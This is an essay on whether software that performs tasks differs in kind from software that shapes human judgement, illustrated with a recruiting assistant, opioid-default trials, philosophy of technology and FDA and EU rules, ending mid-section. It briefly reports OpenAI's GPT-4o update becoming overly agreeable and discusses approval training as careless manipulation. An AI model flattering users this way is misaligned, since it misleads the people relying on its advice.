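# The boundary between software that performs tasks and software that shapes human judgement

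## What task software and judgement-shaping software are

Task software is software that people judge by whether it correctly produces a result they specified, such as a calculator or a program that turns a Word document into a PDF. Judgement-shaping software is software whose output changes what its user believes, prefers or decides, whether or not anyone intended this. Examples include search rankings and a chatbot's answer to someone who is wondering whether to leave a job. People disagree about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree. The question matters more in practice with AI systems that draft, summarise, rank and advise, because one such system does both kinds of work, often in a single session, and the company that runs it can change it at any time. The people who depend on it then have to work out whether the change was an improvement and whether they ever agreed to it.

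One difference between task software and judgement-shaping software is how a user would find a mistake. Someone who has converted a CV can compare the two files and immediately see a missing page or a scrambled table. The standard (same content, new format) existed before the program ran and doesn't change afterwards, and any two users would apply it the same way.

Advice on whom to hire can't be checked against a second file. A manager has to read the advice before she can judge it, and reading it may change the standard she judges it by. If the advice stresses that one applicant changed jobs four times in six years, she may start to give job changes more weight, and the advice will then look sound to her. Outside evidence comes late and is incomplete. After a year the firm knows how the person it hired turned out, but not how the other applicants would have done.

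Influence here means the difference a piece of software makes to a user's belief or decision, compared with not having it or having another version. The term is neutral. A correct warning that an applicant's professional licence has expired is influence, and most managers would welcome it.

### A recruiting assistant

Suppose a manager has 200 applications for one post in an accounts department. She first asks her firm's AI assistant to convert them from a dozen formats into PDFs. For this request the assistant is task software, and she still reads every application.

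Next she has it extract each applicant's qualifications and years of relevant experience into a spreadsheet. She can check most of this against the originals, such as whether an applicant holds a certificate, but it is less clear which experience is relevant. Two years of keeping the books for a family restaurant may or may not count, and if she sorts the spreadsheet by years of relevant experience, that decision affects where the applicant ranks.

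The spreadsheet is dry, so she asks for summaries, and each five-page application becomes four sentences. She could verify every sentence but not the selection of facts, because she never specified which four out of forty she wanted. Two summaries of the same person can both be accurate even if one opens with a career break and the other with a promotion.

Two hundred summaries are still a lot of reading. She asks the assistant to label each application "useful" or "less useful", intending only to decide where to start. She can still open the less useful ones, but with one free afternoon she probably won't. Then she has it rank the useful ones, and finally asks which candidate it would recommend.

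The last answer is clearly not file conversion, but it is hard to say where file conversion stopped. Each request was a small extension of the one before, made in the same window to save time. The labels contain a judgement, but the column for relevant experience already contained a small one. Parts of the recommendation can also still be checked against a specification. If she asked for a chartered accountant and the assistant names someone without the qualification, that is the same kind of error as a missing page. She remains the person who decides throughout, but as the requests progress, she can test a smaller share of the output against something she specified, and she reads a smaller share of the applications herself.

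### Decision support

Software that supplies information or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision is called decision support, and it predates the personal computer. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes a 1966 experiment by Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, in which marketing and production managers planned the manufacture of laundry equipment using an interactive computer model. The managers used a light pen on a 21-inch screen connected by modem to two Univac machines.

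Early theorists of the field wanted to know which decisions a computer could take over and which it could only assist. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who divided decision-making into noticing that a decision is needed, working out the options, and choosing among them. A decision is "structured" if people can write down rules for all three steps. In stock control, for example, a formula gives the quantity to order when stock falls below a set level, and a machine can place the order. In an unstructured decision, such as whether to buy another company, people lack a routine procedure and may not even agree on what makes a solution good, so a person has to supply judgement. The paper excludes payroll because it is pure information handling and involves no decision. File conversion would be excluded for the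 same reason, while choosing a colleague is clearly an unstructured decision.

Gorry and Scott Morton called their boundaries fuzzy and expected the main one to move. Re-ordering stock was once skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, until a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. On this account, judgement becomes a task once somebody works out how to state the criterion. Gorry and Scott Morton also thought it essential to model the decision process before designing the system. The recruiting assistant skips that stage and will rank 200 applicants for a manager who has never set down what makes one better than another.

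The working paper of February 1971 used the phrase "Management Decision Systems"; Power credits the version that appeared in the *Sloan Management Review* later that year with the first use of "decision support system". By the end of the decade the idea had a settled meaning, which Scott Morton (1979), in *Decision Support Systems*, explained with chess. A program that plays alone is meant to replace the player. A program that supports the player can look up famous openings, point out problems with a move the player is considering in the middle game, and calculate the best move when only a few pieces remain. His "acid test" for any such system was whether its results affected the quality of the final decision. A system that never altered a decision would fail, so influence was the purpose from the beginning. The safeguard was that somebody could tell a better decision from a worse one, which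 is easier in chess, where the game has a result, than in hiring, where there is very little to go by.

Steven Alter's field study of 56 decision support systems, which Power also describes, comes closest to the recruiting example. Alter sorted the systems into seven types along a scale. At one end were "file drawer" systems, which retrieved data. Next came tools for analysis, accounting models, simulations and optimisation models, and at the far end were "suggestion models", which suggested a specific decision. The suggestion models worked on fairly structured or well-understood tasks. The systems were also separate products, so a firm that wanted suggestions had to acquire a system for them and would presumably have noticed doing so, whereas the manager with the assistant only has to type another request.

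### Persuasive technology

A second line of research aimed to change people. In *Captology* (1997), B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, introduced the word "captology", formed from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies", to a conference on human-computer interaction. He had benign products in mind, such as a CD-ROM that gets children to eat more fruit and vegetables and a pocket device that helps students spend wisely.

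A year later, *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only if someone who creates, distributes or uses it intends it to persuade. That person may be the designer of a health game, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change his own habits. Fogg's 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, narrowed the definition by ruling out coercion and deception, so a banner advertisement with a false warning about the reader's computer fell outside the field.

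MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google. *Persuasive Systems*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives a current definition of such systems as designed to change decisions as well as attitudes and behaviours.

Judgement-shaping software is a wider category than Fogg's because it includes software that influences people without being intended to. The firm that sells the recruiting assistant may only want to save its customers some reading. In that case the assistant is not persuasive technology by Fogg's definition, but its effect on the manager is the same. Fogg's account of how a tool can persuade still fits the assistant fairly well. A tool can make one course of action easier than another, make it seem achievable, supply information for a decision, or channel people's actions into a pattern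 until they think in terms of it. A "useful" label makes some applications easier to read than others, and after a few rounds of hiring, the manager may start to think of applicants as useful and less useful.

One forecast in the 1998 paper now looks wrong. Fogg advised researchers against spending their time on desktop computers, arguing that persuasive situations mostly occur in normal life and seldom at a desk.

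### How a language model gets its behaviour, and how it changes

The recruiting assistant can move from converting files to recommending people because it runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating how the text so far is likely to continue. The calculation depends on billions of numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models. Engineers start with a base model, which has already learned from a very large body of text, and train it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes responses to prompts. The training system scores them and adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring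 ones less likely. The score combines whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other signals. Approval training means adjusting a model towards responses that people rate highly or prefer. The choice and weighting of signals shape how the finished model behaves.

The model also receives written instructions. *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that every conversation in the company's own apps begins with a system prompt, a text that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic revises this text periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on the model. A firm that builds a recruiting assistant through the API can write its own instructions, perhaps that summaries should be short and put qualifications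 first, and can change them whenever it likes.

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave. It sets an order of priority for conflicting instructions from OpenAI, product developers and users. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In one of the Spec's examples, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may draw on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

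A statement of intended behaviour falls far short of specifying each answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives some reasons why the models do not fully match the document. Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The same post separates mathematics, where success has an objective criterion and intelligence can often replace detailed rules, from questions with no single agreed answer. This is close to the distinction between structured and unstructured decisions drawn 55 years earlier. The recruiting assistant will therefore treat a career break in some way even though there may be no document that specifies how.

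Changing this behaviour is easy for the company that hosts the model. A program on the user's own computer usually stays the same until someone installs a new version, but a hosted model runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can replace it for everybody. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The last update began rolling out on a Thursday and had reached all users by Friday. OpenAI expected the difference to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a regular user could have consulted the old model, the new one, the new one under altered instructions, and the old one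 again. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and conceded that a single default personality could not suit them all.

An update can change how an AI product behaves without changing the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its programming assistant in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the surrounding product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default, and the company reversed the decision after about a month. Another was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The last was an addition to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words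 unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it four days after release.

At first the company had found the complaints hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback, even though the tool wrote code, which a programmer can run and test. A similar word limit in the recruiting assistant's instructions might shorten its summaries from four sentences to two. Each summary would then leave out something from the application, such as a career break or a promotion, but the manager would still have 200 accurate summaries, and they would take half as long to read.

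## Whether the two differ in kind

If an update halved the length of those summaries, they could all still be accurate, but the manager might interview different people. She may be using two kinds of software that share a name, or all software may influence its users to some degree, with file conversion doing so very little. Philosophers debated a version of this question long before chatbots, mostly using guns, knives and bridges as examples.

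Four examples make the arguments easier to compare. A spell-checker underlines "recieve". A navigation app picks a route to the airport. A hospital's prescribing system fills in a default number of tablets, which the doctor can change. A chatbot answers whatever someone types. Most people would call the spell-checker a tool but hesitate to call the chatbot one.

### What the makers intended

Fogg's definition, which requires an intention to persuade, draws the simplest line. It classifies a program by what the people who make, supply or use it are trying to do. A chatbot that sells holidays is persuasive because its makers want people to book holidays, while a spell-checker is not, because its makers want fewer misspelt words. The test also identifies someone to hold responsible.

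Fogg's definition of persuasive technology, which depends on the designer's intent, works badly for the prescribing system. At Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, a doctor who ordered an opioid painkiller used to find the quantity field either blank or already filled in, typically with 30 tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports on a trial that changed the default to 10 at half of the centre's primary care and emergency sites, to see whether doctors would prescribe less. By Fogg's definition, the default of 10 is persuasive technology, but the default of 30 is not unless somebody chose it to make doctors prescribe more. If a technician entered it years earlier to save keystrokes, it was only a convenience. Yet both numbers appeared in the same field, and the reason for choosing 30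 made no difference to how many tablets a patient had left over.

Intent matters for blame. Most people would judge a company that set the field to 30 in order to sell painkillers more harshly than they would judge the technician. But knowing the technician's motives would not help a doctor work out whether the field affects her prescribing.

### Whether tools are neutral

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, denies that any artefact has values in it. Heyndels says explicit defences of this position are hard to find, and names as the clear exception Pitt's 2014 chapter, which takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument in order to reject it. Pitt holds that a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this definition an artefact such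 as a brick has no values, because it can't endorse anything.

Pitt's target is the best-known example in the political theorist Langdon Winner's work. Winner (1980), *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that people can judge machines and structures for the forms of power they embody, as well as for their efficiency and side effects. In Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses so that Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection would stand even if it were true. He asks someone to point to the racism in the blueprint, which gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed. He adds that manufacturers could have defeated the plan by selling lower buses. If the claim is only that engineers make choices that reflect their values,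 Pitt accepts it but considers it trivial, because the same is true of all human decisions.

Pitt's thesis that no artefact contains values gives no way to sort software into two kinds. If the thesis is right, a program that recommends job applicants is as neutral as a PDF converter, and the boundary lies between software and people. The maker of a chatbot could still use the thesis as a defence, arguing that makers supply a tool and users decide what to do with it.

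Miller argues against Pitt using the example of city benches with high bars between the seats. The bars stop homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice them. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Under this rule, the recruiting assistant's scoring formula would embody a value if it deducted points only for career gaps of nine to twelve months, since it is hard to think of a reason for that except a preference against people who take parental leave.

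The rule is less decisive for a trained model, because one can always say that the pattern was in the training data and nobody put it there on purpose. Miller gives an example that suggests how to treat such cases. In a widely watched video from 2009, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The makers presumably never meant to exclude anyone, but the failure may still reveal which users they had in mind.

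Van de Poel and Kroes, two other philosophers Miller discusses, draw a distinction that is more useful here than neutrality, between functions that can be described without reference to a value and functions that hardly can. A knife's function is to cut, and one can describe cutting without mentioning the good or bad ends it might serve. A sea dike's function is to protect against flooding, which is hardly separable from the value of safety. Converting a PDF is like cutting, but finding the best candidate is like flood protection, because nobody can define the task without saying what makes a candidate good. This is a difference in kind, but it is between functions rather than between programs, and the recruiting assistant has functions of both kinds.

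Miller's last reply to Pitt, who calls values in technology trivial, is that they can be durable. If Winner was right, Moses's bridges kept buses out even after social attitudes had changed. Some software also lasts for decades. As late as 2016, computers from the 1970s were still controlling the US nuclear arsenal. A hosted language model can be changed much faster, and OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in about a day. Whatever values such a model has are therefore easier to correct than a bridge, but new ones are just as easy to introduce. What a user learns by carefully examining one version of the assistant may not apply to the next.

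Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, focuses more on how a tool changes the relation between a person and the world than on what the tool contains. New Books Network's summary of his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) contrasts his view with the traditional one that people are moral agents and artefacts are just tools. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim. When someone is shot, he attributes agency to the person and the gun together, though he does not deny that the person is responsible. On this theory, which he calls mediation, a navigation app not only shortens a journey but also turns the driver into someone who follows a line on a screen and sees the city as a set of delays to avoid.

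Pitt would answer that this lets people blame their tools. Machines, he says, don't make anyone do anything. Miller thinks Pitt's view also lets people escape responsibility, as when arms dealers insist that they sell neutral instruments. But Miller also sees a weakness in Verbeek's method, which relies on close description of experience. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. Drivers probably vary in the same way, with some obeying the app and others treating it as a second opinion. To find out which response is typical, somebody has to compare what many people do with and without the tool, because describing one driver's experience in more detail won't show it.

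### Knowledge, facts and judgement

Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher who works on data science, distinguishes technologies by what they handle. The 2022 preprint of Alvarado's *AI as an Epistemic Technology* defined epistemic technologies as those "exclusively and intrinsically designed to enhance our capacities as knowers". The published version (2023) more carefully describes AI as primarily for use in epistemic contexts such as inquiry, where it works on epistemic content such as data through epistemic operations such as prediction and analysis.

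The extra conditions narrow the category. Alvarado points out that without them, anything that helped people acquire knowledge would qualify, including the laboratory coffee maker. The conditions also answer the objection that everything depends on use. People can use a brick as a doorstop, but they can't use hammers to do sums without first making them into something like an abacus. An epistemic technology doesn't have to succeed, so a flawed model still belongs to the category.

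Alvarado's account seems right about what sets AI apart from most machinery, but it doesn't separate task software from judgement-shaping software. A calculator is as epistemic as an abacus, yet it is almost purely task software. The default of 10 tablets is the opposite case, a stored number that doesn't predict or analyse anything but still changes what doctors prescribe. The navigation app meets all of Alvarado's conditions when it forecasts traffic, as does the chatbot when it answers a question about history. The spell-checker meets them too, if looking a word up in a list counts as analysis.

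In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), an essay first published by IVY, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes two kinds of decision, fact-based and judgement-based. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and if an AI system were demonstrably better than a doctor at answering it, a patient would choose the system at once. "What is the proper immigration policy?" has no single right answer, because it depends on what a society values. The same is true of weighing one neighbour's right to play music against another's right to quiet. Schneier uses chess as a model for fact-based decisions. Humans were the best players until the 1990s, then a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, and now the best computer wins without human help. He expects people to keep making the value judgements, while machines apply the rules that people work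 out and send the hard cases back to them.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised good objections. One pointed out that a society could still find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable, even with solid evidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Another recalled that people once thought grandmaster chess required something only humans have, and asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at an ethical question. A third argued that once people agree how to add up everyone's values, there is probably a best answer, and a computer may find it more easily than they can. The last two objections resemble Gorry and Scott Morton's expectation that the line would move as people learned to state their criteria.

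A more damaging objection comes from an argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner, which Pitt relied on and Miller illustrates with a method for casting concrete ceilings. Engineers who ask whether a cheaper method is safe must decide how certain they need to be, and that depends on how they weigh lives against costs. The tumour question has the same structure. A system that reports cancer whenever the probability exceeds 5% will frighten many healthy people, and one that uses a 30% threshold will miss some who are ill. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a patient who reads only "cancerous" or "not cancerous" can't see that anyone did. Schneier could reply that the system should report the probability and leave the threshold to the doctor. That is sensible, but it means that the same scan and model can yield either a fact or a judgement, depending on what the screen displays.

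The prescribing system similarly mixes fact and value. The number 10 depends on both an estimate of how many tablets a typical patient will take and a value judgement about how to weigh a night of untreated pain against leftover opioids in a bathroom cabinet.

### No neutral way to present a choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against a sharp line in *Nudge* (2008). Their example is a school cafeteria, where pupils take more of whatever food comes first. Putting the fruit at the front affects what they eat, but so does putting the cakes there or arranging everything at random. Thaler and Sunstein call a feature of how choices are presented a nudge if it changes people's choices predictably without forbidding anything or making any option much more expensive. They argue that no one can present a choice neutrally, because some arrangement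 is unavoidable.

For the quantity field, this means that 10, 30 and a blank are all arrangements. A blank may leave more of the decision to the doctor, but it also has effects. Bachhuber and colleagues cite two studies in which prescribers lost their default and had to enter a number every time, with mixed results. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the four months before and after one emergency department removed the default for its most prescribed opioid, and reported that prescribing fell.

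The argument applies only to software that presents a choice. The PDF converter doesn't, because the order of the pages comes from the original document. Arrangements also differ from one another, even if none is neutral. An alphabetical list of hotels favours the Abbey over the Windsor, while a list sorted by commission favours whichever hotel pays most. Someone who defends a difference in kind can fairly object that "everything influences" doesn't help us judge which list is worse. Thaler and Sunstein never claimed that all arrangements were equally good, and they would choose the one that leaves people better off by those people's own standards. But comparing arrangements requires knowing how much difference each one makes.

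### Measuring influence

For a particular decision, a feature's influence is a subtraction:

influence = share of users who reach the decision with the feature − share who reach it without

Suppose 400 recruiters, randomly split into two groups of 200, receive the same five applications for the accounts post. Only one group sees the label "recommended" beside a certain applicant. In that group, 110 recruiters (55%) choose her, compared with 80 (40%) in the other. The label's estimated influence is 15 percentage points. Chance could account for some of that, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points.

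The figure describes the group and doesn't show which recruiters the label swayed. It is also a net figure, so it would still be 30 if the label led 40 recruiters to choose her and put off 10 who dislike being told what to do. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. If 52% had chosen her when an earlier version of the assistant called her a "strong match", the new wording would add only 3 points compared with the old wording, but 15 compared with no label. The calculation also doesn't show whether she was the best applicant.

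The trial at Montefiore shows why a comparison group matters. It covered 36 sites, 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients with new opioid prescriptions. At the sites that received the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by almost 16 points, from 38.3% to 54.1%. At the other sites, where the software was unchanged, it rose from 28.4% to 36.0%. Doctors at both groups of sites were becoming more cautious, so roughly half of the apparent effect would have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between the sites, doctors and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 points, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 9.2, and reduced each prescription by about two tablets.

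The trial provided some evidence on whether that was good for patients. Repeat prescriptions, clinic visits and hospital admissions in the following 30 days did not differ significantly. In an exploratory analysis, however, the new default raised repeat prescriptions for the most tightly controlled of the drugs by 4.8 points relative to the others.

A larger study, *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024), is much harder to interpret because it had no comparison group. It covered 191,379 operations in a seven-hospital system that had cut its default from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets that year to 21 in 2021. But the data begin in the month of the change, so nearly all of the 2017 prscriptions were already written under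 the new default. Over the same years, the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20%. The share of prescriptions below the default also nearly doubled, from 17.8% to 34.6%, which can't be explained by doctors leaving the default unchanged. Doctors may have come to see 12 as normal and adjusted downwards from there, or they may have grown warier of opioids for other reasons. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall in average prescription size the new default caused.

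The prescribing system also provides the best argument for a middle view, that task performance and influence are separate measurements that apply to any program. Task performance is the share of outputs that meet what the user specified. Whether the default is 30 or 10, the system's job is to pass on whatever quantity the doctor signs. It can do that equally well with either default, but its influence differs.

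| Program | What the user can check | What the program may change |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Whether the dictionary contains the word | Which of two accepted spellings the writer uses |
| Navigation app | Whether the route reaches the airport, and when | Which roads the driver takes, or whether she goes by train |
| Prescribing system | Whether the pharmacy received the quantity the doctor signed | How many tablets the doctor prescribes |
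| Chatbot | A sum, a quotation or a converted file | What the user believes about whatever she asked |

On this view, even a spell-checker has some influence. One that accepts only American spellings will lead some British writers to change "colour" to "color", though its effect on what they think is presumably close to zero. The same can't be assumed of tools that suggest whole phrases, which researchers have tested in writing experiments. High influence isn't a fault. A navigation app that never changed anyone's route would fail Scott Morton's "acid test" and be useless.

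In practice, good task performance can increase influence. A writer whose spell-checker has been right 99 times will probably accept the hundredth correction without reading it. Influence is also harder to measure for a chatbot than for a quantity field, because a researcher must first name the decision being influenced, and nobody has a list of the decisions that people bring to a chatbot.

Part of the difference in kind remains at the level of single requests. A user can check a result without relying on the result itself only if she had a standard before the program ran. Under US medical-device law, a related test is whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation. Some requests are partial cases, such as the spreadsheet column for "relevant experience". But the distinction classifies requests far better than it classifies programs, and a program that accepts both kinds of request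 falls on both sides of it.

### Influence and manipulation

The size of an influence does not determine whether it is manipulative. If the recruiting assistant warned that an applicant's licence had expired, the share of managers choosing that applicant might fall by 60 percentage points, and no one would call the warning manipulative. A countdown clock beside another applicant's name might shift the share by only 5 points, yet many people would call the clock manipulative.

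Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its concealment. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. They define manipulation as covertly steering another person's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. The target typically doesn't know this is happening and so can't resist it. This explains what is wrong with an app that detects when a user is tired and saves its offers for that moment.

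Michael Klenk replied in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation can happen in full view. People often recognise a guilt trip while they are giving in to it. In his view, manipulators want someone to do or believe something and don't care whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for it. They use whatever works, which may even be a good argument.

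The accounts differ on the tablets. The 10 was in plain view and any doctor could overwrite it, so the influence was hidden only if the doctors did not realise what the number was for or that it affected them. On Klenk's account, visibility doesn't settle whether the influence was manipulative. The researchers chose 10 because it covers three to five days for most people, but the field showed only the number. One line of text beside it ("enough for three to five days for most patients") would have given doctors a reason to agree or disagree with. Calling the trial manipulative still seems too strong to many people, since its purpose was to protect patients. They can say that Klenk's definition identifies a real shortcoming, but that the shortcoming was minor here.

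Klenk's version is easier to apply to AI systems. Approval training rewards answers that users like, and nobody involved needs to conceal anything or have a particular decision in mind. A hidden influencer is hard to find in that process, but it is fairly easy to ask whether the company took care that the answers its users liked also gave them good reasons. It is still disputed whether a lack of care without any specific aim is enough for manipulation, and Klenk's own definition includes an aim.

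### Whether AI models are software at all

*AI Is Not Software* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, would redraw the boundary by arguing that language models do not belong in the same category as other programs. With ordinary software, humans decide what the computer should do and write instructions for it. Those instructions determine how the software fails, and a programmer can test each part against cases specified in advance and then correct the code. Developers instead "grow" a model from data, and the result is a huge set of numbers that no human has chosen or even seen. There is no list of features to test it against. When it misbehaves, its developers train it further or reword its instructions. The model runs on software in the way that a video meeting does, and debugging is no more suited to fixing its behaviour than to fixing a bad meeting.

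Several readers of the essay disagreed. One objected that ordinary programs also contain constants that nobody understands except the engineer who found them by trial and error, and that in practice programmers have only an educated guess about what their code does. Another compared models to weather forecasting packages, whose output is also unpredictable, and noted that a neural network gives the same output twice from the same input and random seeds. The author granted that the description of software was simplified but held to the main point, that the usual intuitions about fixing software fail for these systems. Another commenter described the difference more precisely, saying that people understand the code that multiplies a model's numbers but not the procedure those numbers carry out.

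In the exchange most relevant to the boundary, a critic complained that the essay would classify Stockfish, a conventional chess program, as software and AlphaZero, a neural network, as something else, although both simply produce good moves. Someone then pointed out that Stockfish has included a neural network since version 12 and dropped its hand-written position evaluation in version 16. Stockfish had therefore crossed the essay's line while its users kept asking it for the same thing and judging it the same way.

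How a program was made doesn't decide whether it performs a task or shapes a judgement. A trained model can transcribe a recording, and a listener can check the transcript word by word. The default of 10 tablets involves no machine learning, yet an influence of 7.6 percentage points on the 6,163 prescriptions that followed the change means about 470 more of them were for 10 tablets or fewer.

Training does make influence harder to find. Someone who suspects the quantity field can open the settings, see the number and ask who chose it. A manager who suspects that her assistant has begun to favour applicants with unbroken careers has no setting to check, and the company may never have made a decision about career breaks. After an update, a programmer can compare two versions of a hand-written program line by line, but the manager would learn nothing about her applicants by comparing the numbers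 in two versions of a model. She would have to give both versions the same 200 applications and compare their recommendations, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old one.

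## Where medical and AI law draws the line

Before a company sells decision-support software to hospitals or employers, it has to know which rules apply. Lawmakers have therefore had to draw a line that philosophers still disagree about. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that advises doctors if the software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, the rules for software that helps with hiring depend on whether it counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

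### The FDA's four criteria

Under US law, software for diagnosing or treating disease can be a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version that was 23 days old.

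A software function escapes the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
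4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. Software that works from a radiologist's written finding of a lesion can also meet these criteria, but software that looks for the lesion in the scan cannot. These two criteria have little to do with influence on human judgement, which the other two address.

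The FDA reads the third criterion as allowing software to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, as long as its maker doesn't intend it to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. A program that lists treatments for an irregular heartbeat in order of priority meets the criterion because the doctor still chooses, using whatever else she knows about the patient, whereas a program that issues one specific diagnosis or treatment does not. Thaler and Sunstein would point out that a ranked list also steers doctors, presumably towards whatever comes first, but the FDA accepts that much steering.

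The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. That seems sensible, because otherwise a company could pass the test by adding a bad second option to a good one.

The fourth criterion gives the doctor some grounds for accepting or ignoring a recommendation, which she lacks if the screen shows only the name of a drug. The FDA therefore recommends that makers describe in plain language which data the program needs, how they developed and tested it, and which patients the data represent. The output should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's record. If a program bases a dose on a two-year-old kidney test, for example, showing the test date lets the doctor order a new test first.

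This falls short of letting her repeat the calculation. The program may use machine learning, and its workings may be proprietary. It is easier for her to judge whether the evidence fits her patient than whether the program applied it correctly. The problem is worse with a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation.

In effect, the law relies on a trained person to check the software's recommendations if she has the means and the time to do so. Otherwise, the FDA oversees the software.

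### Chronic and acute back pain

One of the FDA's paired examples shows how much it matters whether a doctor has time to check a recommendation. A program uses the history, symptom duration and recorded clinical findings of patients with chronic low back pain to recommend either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. It meets the criterion on inputs because it analyses no scans. It gives only one recommendation, so on a strict reading it fails the third criterion, but the FDA lists it among the functions against which it does not intend to enforce the rules. If the program recommends referral to a surgeon for someone who has been in pain for eleven months, the doctor has time to go back to the notes, compare them with a guideline and see the patient again the following week.

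Now suppose the patient fell off a ladder an hour ago. A program that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury remains a device under the FDA's oversight, even if it works the same way as the first one. The doctor may have to act within minutes, with no time to read about validation studies. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. It draws a similar line between a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble and one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

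A patient who uses the chronic-pain program at home has plenty of time, but her version is also a device because the statutory exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals. This fits the rest of the scheme, since most patients would struggle to tell whether a clinical study applied to them, however clearly the program described it. Under separate policies, the FDA leaves some low-risk software for patients unregulated.

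The same advice from the same data can therefore have a different legal status depending on who reads it and how soon that person must act. This is consistent with the view that influence depends on the situation as well as the program.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems may be high-risk, including employment, education and migration. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (usually the companies that develop them) must manage the risks, write detailed technical documentation and declare that the systems conform to the rules before selling them.

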